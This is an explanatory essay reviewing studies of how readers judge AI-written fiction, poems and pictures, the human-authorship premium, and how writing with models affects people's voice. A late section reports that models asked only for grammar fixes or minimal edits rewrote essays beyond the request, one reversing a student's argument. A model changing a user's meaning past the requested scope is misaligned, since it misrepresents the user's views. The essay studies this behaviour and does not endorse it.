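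The researchers report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. If readers pick the generated passage 74 times out of 100, the odds of picking it are 74 to 26, or about 2.85 to 1, and the odds of picking the human passage are 26 to 74, or about 0.35 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8.1. The actual ratio for trained readers judging style was 8.16, which means they chose the generated passage about 74% of the time, not the 89% that eight choices to one would give. The ratio is so large because every choice for one passage is also a choice against the other. A ratio of 1 means an even split, and a ratio below 1 means that readers leaned towards the human passage.

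| Judges | Criterion | Models with a prompt only | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Style | 0.16 (AI chosen 29% of the time) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained writers | Quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers | Style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers | Quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

When the models had only a prompt, trained writers chose the human passage nearly three times out of four, while general readers already thought the generated passages were slightly better written. After fine-tuning, both groups chose the generated passages more often. The weakest reversal was in trained writers' judgments of quality. The margin of error for how often they preferred the fine-tuned model runs from about 52% to 63%, so their preference may have been very slight.

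This is partly because fine-tuning removed habits that trained readers dislike, such as clichés. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-generated, flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models, 3% of those from fine-tuned models, and none of the human passages. In the prompted condition, trained writers liked a passage less the more machine-like Pangram rated it, but general readers did not mind.

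Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81, while the writers in the study would have earned $25,000 for the same length. The $81 does not cover the work of shaping the raw text into a book. The researchers also lightly edited the fine-tuned passages, using GPT-4o to correct grammar and inconsistencies, and regenerated the few that copied the original or left out part of the summary.

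The study doesn't show that the models write better than the authors they imitated, because the researchers left the authors' own passages out of the contest in case judges recognised them or found them online. Each fine-tuned model also produced only one passage, so the reversal is based on 30 generated texts, each compared with three human ones. The contest rewarded imitation, and the fine-tuned models had an advantage at this because each had trained on everything its author had published, while the human writers had twenty excerpts and whatever they had read before.

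### What the judges said they liked

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, January 2026) is a follow-up by two of the three researchers, based on the judgments of the 28 writers and 131 general readers. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when models had only a prompt, and preferred the AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. These figures look stronger than the earlier ones mainly because the researchers counted the majority verdict of three experts instead of each expert's choice. If three judges each have a 73% chance of picking the human passage, a majority will pick it more than 80% of the time. The design was the same, and the experts' agreement scores match those in the first paper, so the follow-up seems to be largely a second analysis of the same experiment and adds little independent evidence about which writing people prefer.

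General readers favoured passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One objected to the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for long sentences. The experts wrote longer explanations and paid more attention to the narrator's point of view, imagery and what a character's behaviour revealed. They also agreed with one another far more often. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the experts scored between 0.41 and 0.67, and the general readers between 0.07 and 0.22 on quality. A 70% overall preference among general readers therefore does not mean that they agreed on which passages were good.

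A few weeks after the contest, the researchers interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them cases in which they had chosen a generated passage over another writer's. One felt "pretty horrified". Another worried that they had looked mainly for readability and passed over something more unusual. Some said they could no longer trust their own judgment of good writing. This could be an overreaction, since the experts had usually chosen human work over the output of prompted models, and generated writing had won only when the models were trained on a single author's complete works.

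### Stories and poems in 2026

In August 2026, newspapers reported that readers could not tell AI-written short stories from human ones. They were covering *Bot or not*, a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. *Bot or not* used three stories by human authors and three AI versions of them. In the first experiment, according to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, 1,498 adults each read one story. The researchers told half of them that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it. Readers rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing, but they also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written.

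Every reader in that experiment had been told something about the author, so the test was not fully blind. But the researchers assigned the labels independently of the stories' real origins, so the comparison between human and AI stories is still fair. In two further experiments, 905 people read both kinds of story and did no better than chance at guessing which was which. People more familiar with AI guessed better, but people more familiar with literature did not. For the published version, The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that only four in ten participants correctly identified the AI stories, and Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) puts the number of participants at 1,682. A December 2 radio item, Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026), covers the same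 paper, so the August and December reports count as one piece of evidence.

Two informal tests gave similar results. Chakrabarty and Ginsburg's paper mentions a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026, in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and generated passages and 54% preferred the generated ones. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence asked visitors to his blog to rate eight stories of about 350 words, some by established writers and some by AI. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, the visitors couldn't reliably tell the difference and preferred the AI stories. Participants in both tests chose to take part, and Lawrence used only eight stories, so these results are best treated as supporting evidence for the controlled studies.

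*Creating a digital poet* (Tohar, Hayat and Leshem, February 2026) tested what happens when people put far more work into the model, through a seven-month poetry workshop with GPT-4 in Hebrew. In each session, two of the researchers introduced a poetic principle, asked for a poem, criticised it and asked for revisions. The model then summarised the lesson for later use. Asked to pick a pen name, it produced "Naomi Efron", and a commercial publisher has since released a collection under that name. GPT-4 learned to write coherent free verse, but never managed consistent rhyme and metre in Hebrew.

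The researchers then showed fifty humanities students and graduates three poems by Efron and three by established poets, without saying how many there were of each. Readers judged the human poems to be human 54% of the time and the generated ones 52% of the time. With only 150 judgments of each kind, the test could have missed a moderate ability to tell them apart. The margin of error on the gap runs from 14 points in favour of the generated poems to 18 points in favour of the human ones. Tohar and colleagues did not ask which poems people liked, and they acknowledge that the result does not mean the poems are equal in literary value.

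### Why the results differ

The largest disagreement, between trained and general readers in the contest with prompted models, is mostly about what each group notices. Years of writing workshops teach readers to dislike clichés and over-explanation, while someone reading for pleasure may welcome the explanation. Training didn't help the students who read Efron's poems, but those poems had been revised over months of criticism, and the researchers had picked 18 of 30 to avoid near-duplicates and cover more topics. Training also helped much less when the text came from fine-tuned models, which had lost many of the habits that trained readers object to. It therefore seems to help people spot particular faults, and to help less when those faults are gone.

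Porter and Machery used GPT-3.5, Tohar and colleagues used GPT-4, and Chakrabarty and colleagues used models from 2024. It is unclear whether trained writers would still clearly beat prompted models. Far stronger models were available by late 2026, but a model can improve enormously at mathematics or coding without getting better at avoiding clichés. Repeating the prompted half of the experiment with current models would settle this cheaply.

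None of these experiments tested a whole book. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend short passages by pointing out that any longer work has to sustain the same voice and quality, but a novel also depends on whether the ending follows from the beginning and whether the characters stay interesting. The researchers said that the models of the time could not keep plot and theme together over thousands of words without human help, though they expected this to change. Even within 450 words, both the writers and the models worked from a summary of a scene that a well-known author had invented. The results are therefore much better evidence of how well a model can write a given scene than of whether it can invent a good one.

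### What a blind preference says about expression

These tests weaken the claim that readers can recognise a human mind behind the words. In Porter and Machery's experiment, readers did no better than chance at telling AI poems from poems by Plath, Dickinson and Whitman, and some took difficult human poems as evidence of a machine. They should have done better if, as many people assume, writing by someone with real feelings sounds different from writing by a system without them, or if sincerity comes through to the audience, as Tolstoy hoped. Pictures seem not much easier to tell apart, judging by the AI Art Turing Test, an informal online quiz from 2024.

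The tests also weaken Chiang's claim that the choices left to the model are dull, at least for general readers and short texts. But a judge's preference for a passage doesn't show whether anyone meant the words.

One pair of passages from the contest imitates a scene in Marilynne Robinson's novel *Housekeeping* in which the narrator thinks about craving, a missing woman named Sylvie, and a statue of a woman unlike Lot's wife. The fine-tuned model's version includes the words "her absence was a thing so full of longing it became a presence". A trained judge singled out the sentence containing these words for its rhythm, and general readers may well find it moving. In Peter Kivy's terms, it is expressive of longing. But the scene and its longing came from Robinson, through a summary, and nobody in the experiment wrote the passage because they missed someone.

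The human competitor was in much the same position, imitating Robinson for $75 with the events and images already fixed. Such work can involve real skill and perhaps some feeling, but it is very different from writing the birthday poem about the boat. We can therefore learn least about expression from the contest with the best-trained judges, because its design removed most of what the human writers might have wanted to say. Porter and Machery's poets had written from their own lives and also lost, but their judges mostly didn't know their work and may have spent only a short time on each poem.

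After the interviews, Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that many of the writers began to value writing more for the process and intention behind it and less for the quality of the result. This view suits people who have just lost a contest on quality, but it is also close to what most theories of expression have long held. A blind test removes the information a reader would need to judge process and intention. The sister's brother, for example, was there when the boat sank. If he had never heard of the boat and read her poem beside a smoother one, both without names, he would probably not choose hers.

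## Why does a work lose value when people learn that a machine made it?

Outside experiments, people usually know or assume something about who made a work, and that belief changes how they judge it. This change is called the label effect. The extra value people give a work when they believe a person made it is called the human premium.

To measure the label effect, researchers show everyone the same work and randomly tell some participants that a person made it and others that a machine did. Only the label differs, so any gap in average ratings too large to be chance must come from the label. One drawback is that the researchers have to lie to some participants. They also can't learn from this design whether human or generated work is better, because everyone sees the same work.

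### Pictures with random labels

In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues asked 149 people to rate 30 AI-generated paintings. They randomly assigned each painting the label "human-created" or "AI-created" for each participant. Ratings were higher under the human label, but the size of the gap depended on the question. The gap was 0.17 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely ratings vary) for how much people liked a painting and 0.22 for how beautiful they found it, both of which psychologists regard as small. It was 0.47 for how profound the painting seemed and 0.61 for how much money it would be worth.

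In *Defending humankind* (2023), Millet, Buehler and colleagues concluded that people rate AI art lower to protect a worldview in which only humans are creative. Across four experiments with 1,708 participants, people found the same work less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as AI-made. The effect was stronger among those who believe that only humans can be creative. According to UBC News' *People dislike AI art because it threatens their humanity* (2023), the pattern held for music as well as paintings.

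The evidence that people value a work less when they learn a machine made it is stronger than the evidence that they do so because they feel threatened. Someone who thinks creativity requires a mind could call an AI picture less creative without feeling threatened by it.

### Stories and poems

*Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), an early study by Raj, Berg and Seamans, found that disclosing the use of AI made no meaningful difference to how people rated short stories. But their later paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, found a lasting penalty across sixteen experiments on creative writing. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports that the experiments involved 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024, and that disclosure lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%.

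The researchers tried to shrink the penalty by changing the narrator's perspective, giving the AI a name and a personality, and describing it as a tool that people use, but none of these changes worked reliably. Their final experiment used five human-written stories that had won a magazine's competition between 2018 and 2022. Readers lowered their ratings by almost exactly the same amount whether they were told that an AI had written the stories or that a person had written them with an AI's help.

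Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for crediting a story to an AI. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two uplifting summer stories of about 200 words each, and each participant read one. The story was credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", to "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing", or to no one. On a seven-point scale combining creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the average was 4.72 for J. Taylor, 4.52 for Claude and 4.37 with no author, differences small enough to be due to chance.

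### Why the results differ

Sample size probably accounts for most of the disagreement. Only 160 readers in Todasco and Cesare's experiment saw either label, so the margin of error on the gap of 0.20 runs from about a quarter of a point in Claude's favour to more than 0.6 in J. Taylor's. A penalty of 6.2% would have been about 0.3 points, well within that range. They would have needed roughly 400 readers per label to detect a gap that size reliably, and they say their sample was too small to detect small effects.

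Reactions also varied with participants' opinion of AI. Those with a low opinion were less willing to recommend the story when it was attributed to Claude, while those with a high opinion showed no such gap. Some people also pay no attention to labels. About 14% of Todasco and Cesare's original participants could not correctly say afterwards who had supposedly written the story, although the attribution had appeared directly above it.

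People may notice labels more when they see both kinds. Bellaiche and colleagues' participants saw about fifteen of each, whereas Todasco and Cesare's saw at most one label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar case from Airbnb, where an AI label on a host's profile lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Seeing both kinds of label can't be the whole explanation, since Raj and colleagues gave each reader a single piece of writing and still found a penalty.

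The size of the loss may also depend on which human is named as the author. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had GPT-4 write a story in the style of Jason Brown, an acclaimed author. All 654 participants first read a short biography of Brown, and half then learned that ChatGPT had written the story. That half rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, with some of the largest drops for authenticity and literary merit. Part of that gap may reflect Brown's reputation. Raj and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their experiments by crediting the human version to "a participant in a prior study", and it still did better than the version credited to AI.

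Abel and Johnson also tested whether the lower opinion affected readers' behavior. They stopped the story in the middle and asked how much of a fifty-cent bonus readers would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes of dull transcription work they would do for it. Some of these offers were carried out, so readers had a reason to answer honestly. The two groups offered nearly the same amount of money, within 0.2 cents, and nearly as much work. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, most often because they found it more meaningful. Those readers rated the AI-labelled story half a standard deviation lower, but they too offered about as much for the ending under either label.

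People in this experiment said they valued human work more, but their offers didn't reflect it. The test was limited, though, because people made their offers in private, when they were already halfway through the story and wanted to know what happened, and fifty cents is very little money. Someone choosing a novel as a present might behave differently.

### Queneau's bus passenger

Whether a passage sounds like Cockney slang should not depend on who wrote it. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) tested whether authorship labels affect even this kind of judgment. They took thirty passages from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells a trivial incident on a bus in ninety-nine styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. For each style, the 556 participants saw both versions and picked the one that matched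 it better.

| What participants saw | How often people chose GPT-4's version | How often 13 AI models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points. The human label again named a celebrated writer, and Haverals and Martin tested neutral wording such as "Human-authored" only on the AI models.

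People kept to their own judgment when they could check the text for mistakes. One style was a lipogram that had to avoid the letter "e". Wright's translation followed the rule, but GPT-4's version broke it nine times. Twelve of 31 people chose GPT-4's version when it was labeled correctly, and only six of 33 chose it when it was credited to Queneau. The groups are tiny, but there is no sign that a famous name made people excuse the mistakes.

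The models' shift was two and a half times as large, at 34.3 points, and they also had to give reasons for their choices. In the Cockney exercise, Mistral Medium 3 dismissed GPT-4's version as "standard English with occasional slang" when it was labeled correctly, but called it "more natural and less forced" when it was labeled as human. Haverals and Martin suggest that models absorbed the prejudice from human writing and from the human preferences used in training. If so, this weakens the idea that the preference for work labeled human must come from a threatened sense of human uniqueness, since the models can hardly be protecting their own. Associating "AI-generated" with "worse" would be enough to produce the preference.

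### Effort as a source of value

Todasco and Cesare's author labels barely moved readers' ratings of a 200-word story, but they changed how long readers thought it had taken to write. The typical guess was 148 minutes for J. Taylor, 75 minutes with no author named and 6 minutes for Claude. The guess for J. Taylor works out to about eighty words an hour.

Psychologists call the tendency to judge quality by apparent effort the effort heuristic. Under every label, readers who guessed a longer writing time enjoyed the story more. But the enjoyment may have come first, since someone who likes a story may conclude that the author worked hard on it. Todasco and Cesare estimate that if the guesses about time drove enjoyment, the Claude label should have lowered enjoyment by 0.6 to 1 point through effort alone, but the actual gap was about 0.2. Either the AI label also raised enjoyment in some other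 way, perhaps through surprise that a machine could write so well, or much of the link exists because readers who enjoyed the story guessed a longer time.

In Bellaiche and colleagues' second experiment, with 148 people, the advantage of the human label mostly disappeared once the researchers took account of how much effort, emotion, story and personal meaning people saw in a picture. At the same effort rating, people liked a picture slightly more under the AI label, except at the very top of the scale. In Raj and colleagues' experiments, perceived authenticity accounted for the penalty for the AI label every time the researchers measured it. People therefore seem to mark a work down largely because the label leads them to think that nobody took trouble over it or meant it. But these analyses compare opinions from the same person, so they cannot establish which opinion came first.

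Effort is a better reason to value some works than others. If a sister spends two evenings writing her brother a birthday poem, those evenings are part of the present, and he is right to care about them. In a stranger's short story, effort is mostly a rough sign of skill or care. Few people think less of a good song because the composer wrote it in twenty minutes.

### Fifty pictures without labels

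Pictures and poems online often have no reliable label, so people decide for themselves who made them. The largest body of evidence on how they decide comes from the AI Art Turing Test, a quiz that the blogger Scott Alexander ran in autumn 2024. According to Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, about 11,000 readers judged 24 pictures by human artists and 26 from image generators. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

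Alexander deliberately made the test hard by picking respected human works, discarding generated pictures with garbled text or deformed hands, and avoiding the glossy look that many people associate with DALL-E. So the result shows that people struggle to tell good generated pictures from good human ones, but it is much weaker evidence about the average generated picture online.

Many readers went by style. They took every Impressionist picture for human work except a village scene by Gauguin, the only one a person had painted. About 60% thought that a painting by Ingres was AI-generated, possibly because it contains Greek letters that look like gibberish in English. Practice helped somewhat, and professional artists averaged 66% correct. An artist friend of Alexander's said that the ornament covering a generated picture called *Ancient Gate* gave it away because it did not depict anything,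 even a worn version of something. Human artists who don't know what a detail should be tend to leave it vague, the friend said.

Alexander also asked readers to name their favourite picture, and the two most popular were both AI-generated. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the full set of answers in *Beauty Is Human*. Of the 9,152 people who named a favourite and judged whether a human made it, 76.6% said a human had. Everyone else judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time.

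That comparison could mislead if some people call nearly everything human-made, or if favourites look more human-made to everybody. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each person's judgement of their favourite with other people's judgements of that picture and the same person's judgements of the other 49. People were still 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite.

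The gap was almost the same for generated favourites (21.8 points) as for human ones (22.4), so recognising famous paintings can't explain it. It was 22.6 points among people who had never seen any of the pictures. It appeared for all fifty pictures, including *Ancient Gate*, which 22% of its fans and 9% of everyone else took for human work. People who said they looked for technical errors, such as misshapen hands, showed it as strongly as people who said they trusted their sense of good art.

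People's opinions of AI art made surprisingly little difference to how often they chose a generated picture as their favourite and believed that a human had made it. Across all five levels of opinion, the share who did so stayed between 33.5% and 40.8%. Among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose a generated favourite and 80% of those thought it was human work, which comes to about 37% of the group. Among its warmest supporters, 60% chose a generated favourite and 56% of those thought it was human work, or about 34% of the group.

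The critics had the highest average accuracy on the test, at about 64%. Alexander suggests that they may be tired of the many similar-looking generated images, which he left out of the test. But a low opinion of AI art can also persist if people tend to assume that the pictures that move them were made by humans. They will then rarely notice when an AI picture moves them, and can go on believing that it never happens.

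### What the quiz cannot separate

The 22-point gap is a link between two opinions held by the same person, and at least four processes could produce it:

- **Belief raises liking.** Someone decides that a person painted a picture and enjoys it more as a result. This is the human premium, working without a label.
- **Liking raises belief.** Someone is moved by a picture and takes the feeling as evidence that there must be a person behind it.
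- **Something else raises both.** A picture strikes someone as deliberate, for example, and that impression makes it seem both better and more human.
- **People want to be consistent.** Having given one answer, they give another that fits it.

The quiz asked people for their favourite picture after they had judged them all, so they could have picked from the ones they had already called human. Chen and colleagues checked this with data from Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. Each extra point on a seven-point quality scale went with an 11.5-percentage-point rise in the chance that they answered "human". The order of the questions therefore doesn't explain the link between liking a work and thinking a human made it, but readers may still have privately suspected who wrote a poem before rating it.

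Other evidence is mixed. The gap was largest, at 24.8 points, among people who dislike AI art. They presumably care most about human authorship, so this fits the idea that believing a person made a work leads people to like it more. But the gap was still 16.6 points among people who rate AI art highly, which fits the idea that liking a work leads people to believe a person made it. In the poetry data, poems that readers took for human scored 0.89 points higher than poems they took for AI. In other groups of the same experiment, naming a poet instead of an AI raised ratings by 0.81 points. These similar differences suggest that people's own guesses could matter about as much as labels do, but they don't prove that the guesses caused the ratings.

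People may like a picture more because they believe a human made it, or they may believe a human made it because they like it. To tell which, an experiment would have to change one of these opinions while keeping the picture the same. Chen and colleagues suggest giving people pleasure unrelated to the picture, then pointing out where it came from. The reminder should weaken the link between liking and belief if people were using their pleasure as evidence of a human maker, but change little if the belief was causing the pleasure.

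The quiz drew only people who visited one blog and chose to take it, and they probably follow AI more closely than most people do. In *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, the game designer Frank Lantz relays a more basic objection from the journalist Max Read, that the quiz measures reactions to image files stripped of all context, which is different from reacting to art. This objection raises the question of how much of that context should count.

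### Is the human premium a bias?

Philosophers had this argument about forgery long before AI image generators existed. In 1937 a leading expert declared one of Han van Meegeren's fakes to be Vermeer's masterpiece. The painting's reputation collapsed when van Meegeren confessed in 1945, even though it looked the same as before.

Lessing (1965), in *What is wrong with a forgery?*, argued that the collapse had nothing to do with the painting's beauty. Whatever people had admired in its light and composition was still there after the confession. Van Meegeren lacked originality. Vermeer had worked out a new way of painting in the seventeenth century, and repeating it in the 1930s was a much smaller achievement. Lessing thought this mattered for art history but was not an aesthetic fault. The novelist Arthur Koestler was harsher and blamed snobbery. His example was a friend who hung a Picasso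 drawing by the stairs when she thought it was a print, then moved it somewhere more prominent when she learned it was an original.

On this view, it is a bias to value a work more because a human made it. If people found a picture beautiful, learning that a machine made it cannot make it ugly. The label experiments are good evidence for this view. Bellaiche and colleagues compare their result to an experiment in which people preferred wine that they falsely believed was expensive. The shift in Haverals and Martin's experiment is even harder to defend, because who wrote a passage has no bearing on how well it imitates a style. And if people take beauty as a sign of a human maker, they credit humans with some work that image generators made.

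In *Artistic Crimes*, Dutton argues that forgery makes an aesthetic difference. He holds that every work of art is the result of a performance, meaning that somebody did something with certain means and against certain difficulties. Appreciating the work partly means appreciating what that person achieved. Dutton imagines a listener who is dazzled by the speed of a piano recording, then learns that an engineer sped up the tape. The sound has not changed, but the listener had been admiring a feat the pianist never performed. His disappointment comes from having been mistaken about what he was hearing, not from snobbery.

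On this view, a label gives people information they need. Knowing that a generator produced a minutely detailed painting in seconds should change anyone's opinion of the detail. A strange word in a poem is more worth puzzling over if somebody chose it than if it was a likely next word. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of psychological research, reports that information about an artist's intentions and skill increases people's understanding and interest more than their pleasure. The gaps that Bellaiche and colleagues found were much larger for profundity and worth than for liking and beauty, which fits this well.

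Dutton objects to forgery because it misrepresents the performance behind a work, so his objection doesn't apply to a picture honestly labelled as AI-generated. People can judge whatever performance went into the picture, including that of a user who spent months steering the model. His view rules out admiring a feat that never happened, but it gives no reason to treat generated work as worthless.

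Walter Benjamin, the German critic whose essay title Lantz is playing on, explained the value of an original differently. In "The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction" (1936), he argued that an original has an "aura", which comes from its existence in one place and from everything that has happened to it there. Even a perfect copy lacks that history. He thought that photography and film were dissolving the aura, and he partly welcomed this because he hoped that art freed from ritual could serve democratic politics.

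Benjamin's argument about aura, often cited against AI art, doesn't explain the human premium very well. Photographs, digital paintings and printed poems made by people have no unique original either. If people missed the aura of a unique object, an AI label should make no difference to a short story on a screen. It does make a difference, so the premium must come from the maker and what the maker did, which Dutton's account explains.

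Both answers therefore describe part of what the experiments measure. If the label is true, people who say that a generated picture is worth less or is less profound are mostly judging correctly that it lacks anyone's achievement or meaning. When they say that it is less beautiful, or that the same passage sounds less like Cockney, they are letting that judgment affect questions it has no bearing on. In Bellaiche and colleagues' data, the label's effect on ratings of beauty is about a third the size of its effect on ratings of worth and profundity.

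Achievement doesn't fully explain the loss of value. The sister's birthday poem, with its overlong lines, is not much of a feat, but her brother would value it anyway because it is from her. These experiments measured only how much a machine label lowers the value people place on pictures and stories by strangers, where the author's identity matters least.

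## Does working with a model support a person's own voice or replace it?

People who write or draw with a model have a stake in whether the result still conveys what they think and sounds like them. A person's voice here means the opinions, habits and turns of phrase that make a text recognisably theirs. Models help people who struggle to put things into words, but in some experiments the people who took the most help said the result no longer sounded like them.

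### Who gains from the help

Beginners gain the most in rated quality from working with a model. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. About a third wrote alone. The others could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence story idea, either once or up to five times, but they couldn't paste the idea into their story. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help.

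Stories by writers who could request five ideas from a model scored 8.1% higher for novelty than stories by people who wrote alone, and 9% higher for usefulness, which meant roughly how publishable the story was. Everyone had first taken a quick test of inventiveness, listing ten words as unlike one another as possible. Writers who did well on the test gained almost nothing from the ideas. Among those who did badly, the five ideas raised ratings of how well written the story was by up to 26.6% and ratings of enjoyment by up to 22.6%, which put them level with the most inventive writers.

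Newer models also raise the quality of essays. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, analysed short essays by 247 people, some of whom had GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 commenting on their drafts as they wrote. Having a single assistant raised the average score by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. GPT-5.2 scored the essays, though its scores agreed fairly well with human raters'. The writers with a single assistant also reported the lowest confidence in writing well on their own afterwards.

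Without a model's help, some disabled people can speak only very slowly. People who type to speak usually manage 12 to 18 words a minute, compared with 125 to 185 for ordinary speech. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes how its lead author, who has typed to speak for over a decade, fine-tuned a model on seven months of his own messages and then used its suggestions every day for three months. The model picked up his multicultural way of talking, which generic autocomplete tends to miss.

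The tool also had drawbacks for him. Because he knew he was recording himself for the model, he stopped swearing and avoided certain jokes. He then removed expressions from the data that he didn't want a model to produce unprompted, and ended up with a "well-behaved" version of himself. Sometimes the model suggested intimate details of his life when he was with the wrong people. This is one man's experience with a tool he designed himself, so it can't show how common these problems are, but few other accounts follow a user for this long.

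People writing in a second language can use a model to remove errors that distract from what they have to say. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) cites two 2025 studies in which model assistance narrowed the gap between native and non-native writers. People can also think in their own language and have a model translate at the end.

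Artists who use AI tools often describe them as extensions of their own work. The producer Lynn Rogoff, who used image, voice and animation generators to rework an older project about Sacajawea, said in *AI and Art* in Communications of the ACM that human creativity and intent had guided every step. The painter Hugh Leeman made half of a series from imagination and half by copying generated images in oils, so that viewers could not tell which was which. He still fears that future generations will lose some control over their creativity. Both artists had developed a voice before they used these tools, so their accounts are a poor guide to how the tools affect beginners.

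### A hundred essays about money and happiness

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a model. The other 55 could use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked.

Some people barely used the model, so the researchers split the 55 into 28 light users and 27 heavy users. Light users were those who reported generating less than 40% of their text with the model and whose chat logs confirmed it.

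GPT-4o then classified each essay as neutral or arguing for one side. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 40 out of 100 people writing alone had stayed neutral, about 68 out of 100 heavy users would have too.

Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice. The difference in voice was very unlikely to be due to chance, while the difference in creativity was barely statistically significant. Their essays contained about half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion. Yet heavy users were as satisfied with the result as people who wrote alone, and reported struggling about as much. Light users' ratings and essays resembled those of people who wrote alone.

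The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money, or no wish to spend time on the question, may be more likely to let the model write the essay and to take no side. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2025 National Literacy Trust survey in which students who enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking to a model's text, while students who struggled were more likely to use it unchanged. We therefore can't infer from the 68.9% figure how heavy use would affect a typical writer.

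The random assignment still suggests that the model caused at least part of the loss of voice. People without a model should have included about the same mix of would-be heavy and light users as people with one. If the model made no difference, and heavy users were simply people who never feel that an essay sounds like them, then light users should have rated their essays as more in their own voice than people without a model did, to balance out the heavy users' low ratings. Instead, light users and people without a model gave similar ratings. The argument is only approximate with groups this small, and it extends to the neutral essays only if light users took sides about as often as people who wrote alone.

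### When the request is only for an edit

A more careful writer might draft the whole text and use a model only to tidy it. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this on 86 essays for or against self-driving cars, which university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised every draft after an expert commented on it.

The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They asked each model for five kinds of revision: a general improvement, minimal edits, grammar corrections, a completion and an expansion. They then converted each text into numbers that represent its meaning and compared how much the students' and the models' revisions had changed that meaning.

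The students revised their essays with small changes in different directions. All three models made larger changes in the same direction, towards support for self-driving cars, and produced essays unlike anything a student had written. Completing and expanding an essay changed it most, but the models also changed essays considerably when asked only for minimal edits or better grammar. When asked for minimal edits, they still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%, whereas the students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

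One student argued that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh "the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", reversing the student's reason. It kept the conclusion, which no longer followed, but deleted "perhaps". In another essay, Gemini 2.5 Flash removed a joke about *Back to the Future* while expanding the text.

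The students may have changed little because revising is work, so their restraint doesn't prove they edited well. Their edits are still a fair benchmark for a request to change as little as possible. The expert comments don't explain the drift either, because the models moved the essays further without them. A bigger limitation is that the essays covered only one topic and the researchers used small, cheap models. Stronger models may be better at correcting only the grammar when told to, and it would be easy to repeat the test with them.

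Edits like these may do more harm to the voices of people whose English differs from the standard English that models tend to produce. *The Cost of Perfect English* (2026) compares second-language students' argumentative essays with revisions by four models. The revisions kept the main claims but lost most of the pronouns that address the reader and most of the rhetorical questions. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) found a similar pattern when five models processed 1,490 texts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. For example, the models would replace "Kindly" with "Please" while keeping the meaning.

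Both studies find less change in meaning than Abdulhai and colleagues do. Part of the difference may lie in what counts as meaning, since an essay can keep its main claim and still lose a "perhaps". Some writers will also welcome the change. A Nigerian engineer applying for a job in London may want her letter to sound as if a Londoner wrote it. The loss is more troubling if she asked only for help with commas and doesn't notice that the model changed more than that.

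Professionals also delegate their judgments to AI. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 18,000 peer reviews for a 2026 machine-learning conference, with one review classified as human-written and one as AI-generated by the detector Pangram for each of 9,000 papers. The generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones, and commented less on clarity and more on reproducibility. Because each paper had both kinds of review, differences between papers can't explain these results, although reviewers who delegate the job may differ from those who don't. The conference had forbidden generated reviews because it wanted the opinion of the expert who signed.

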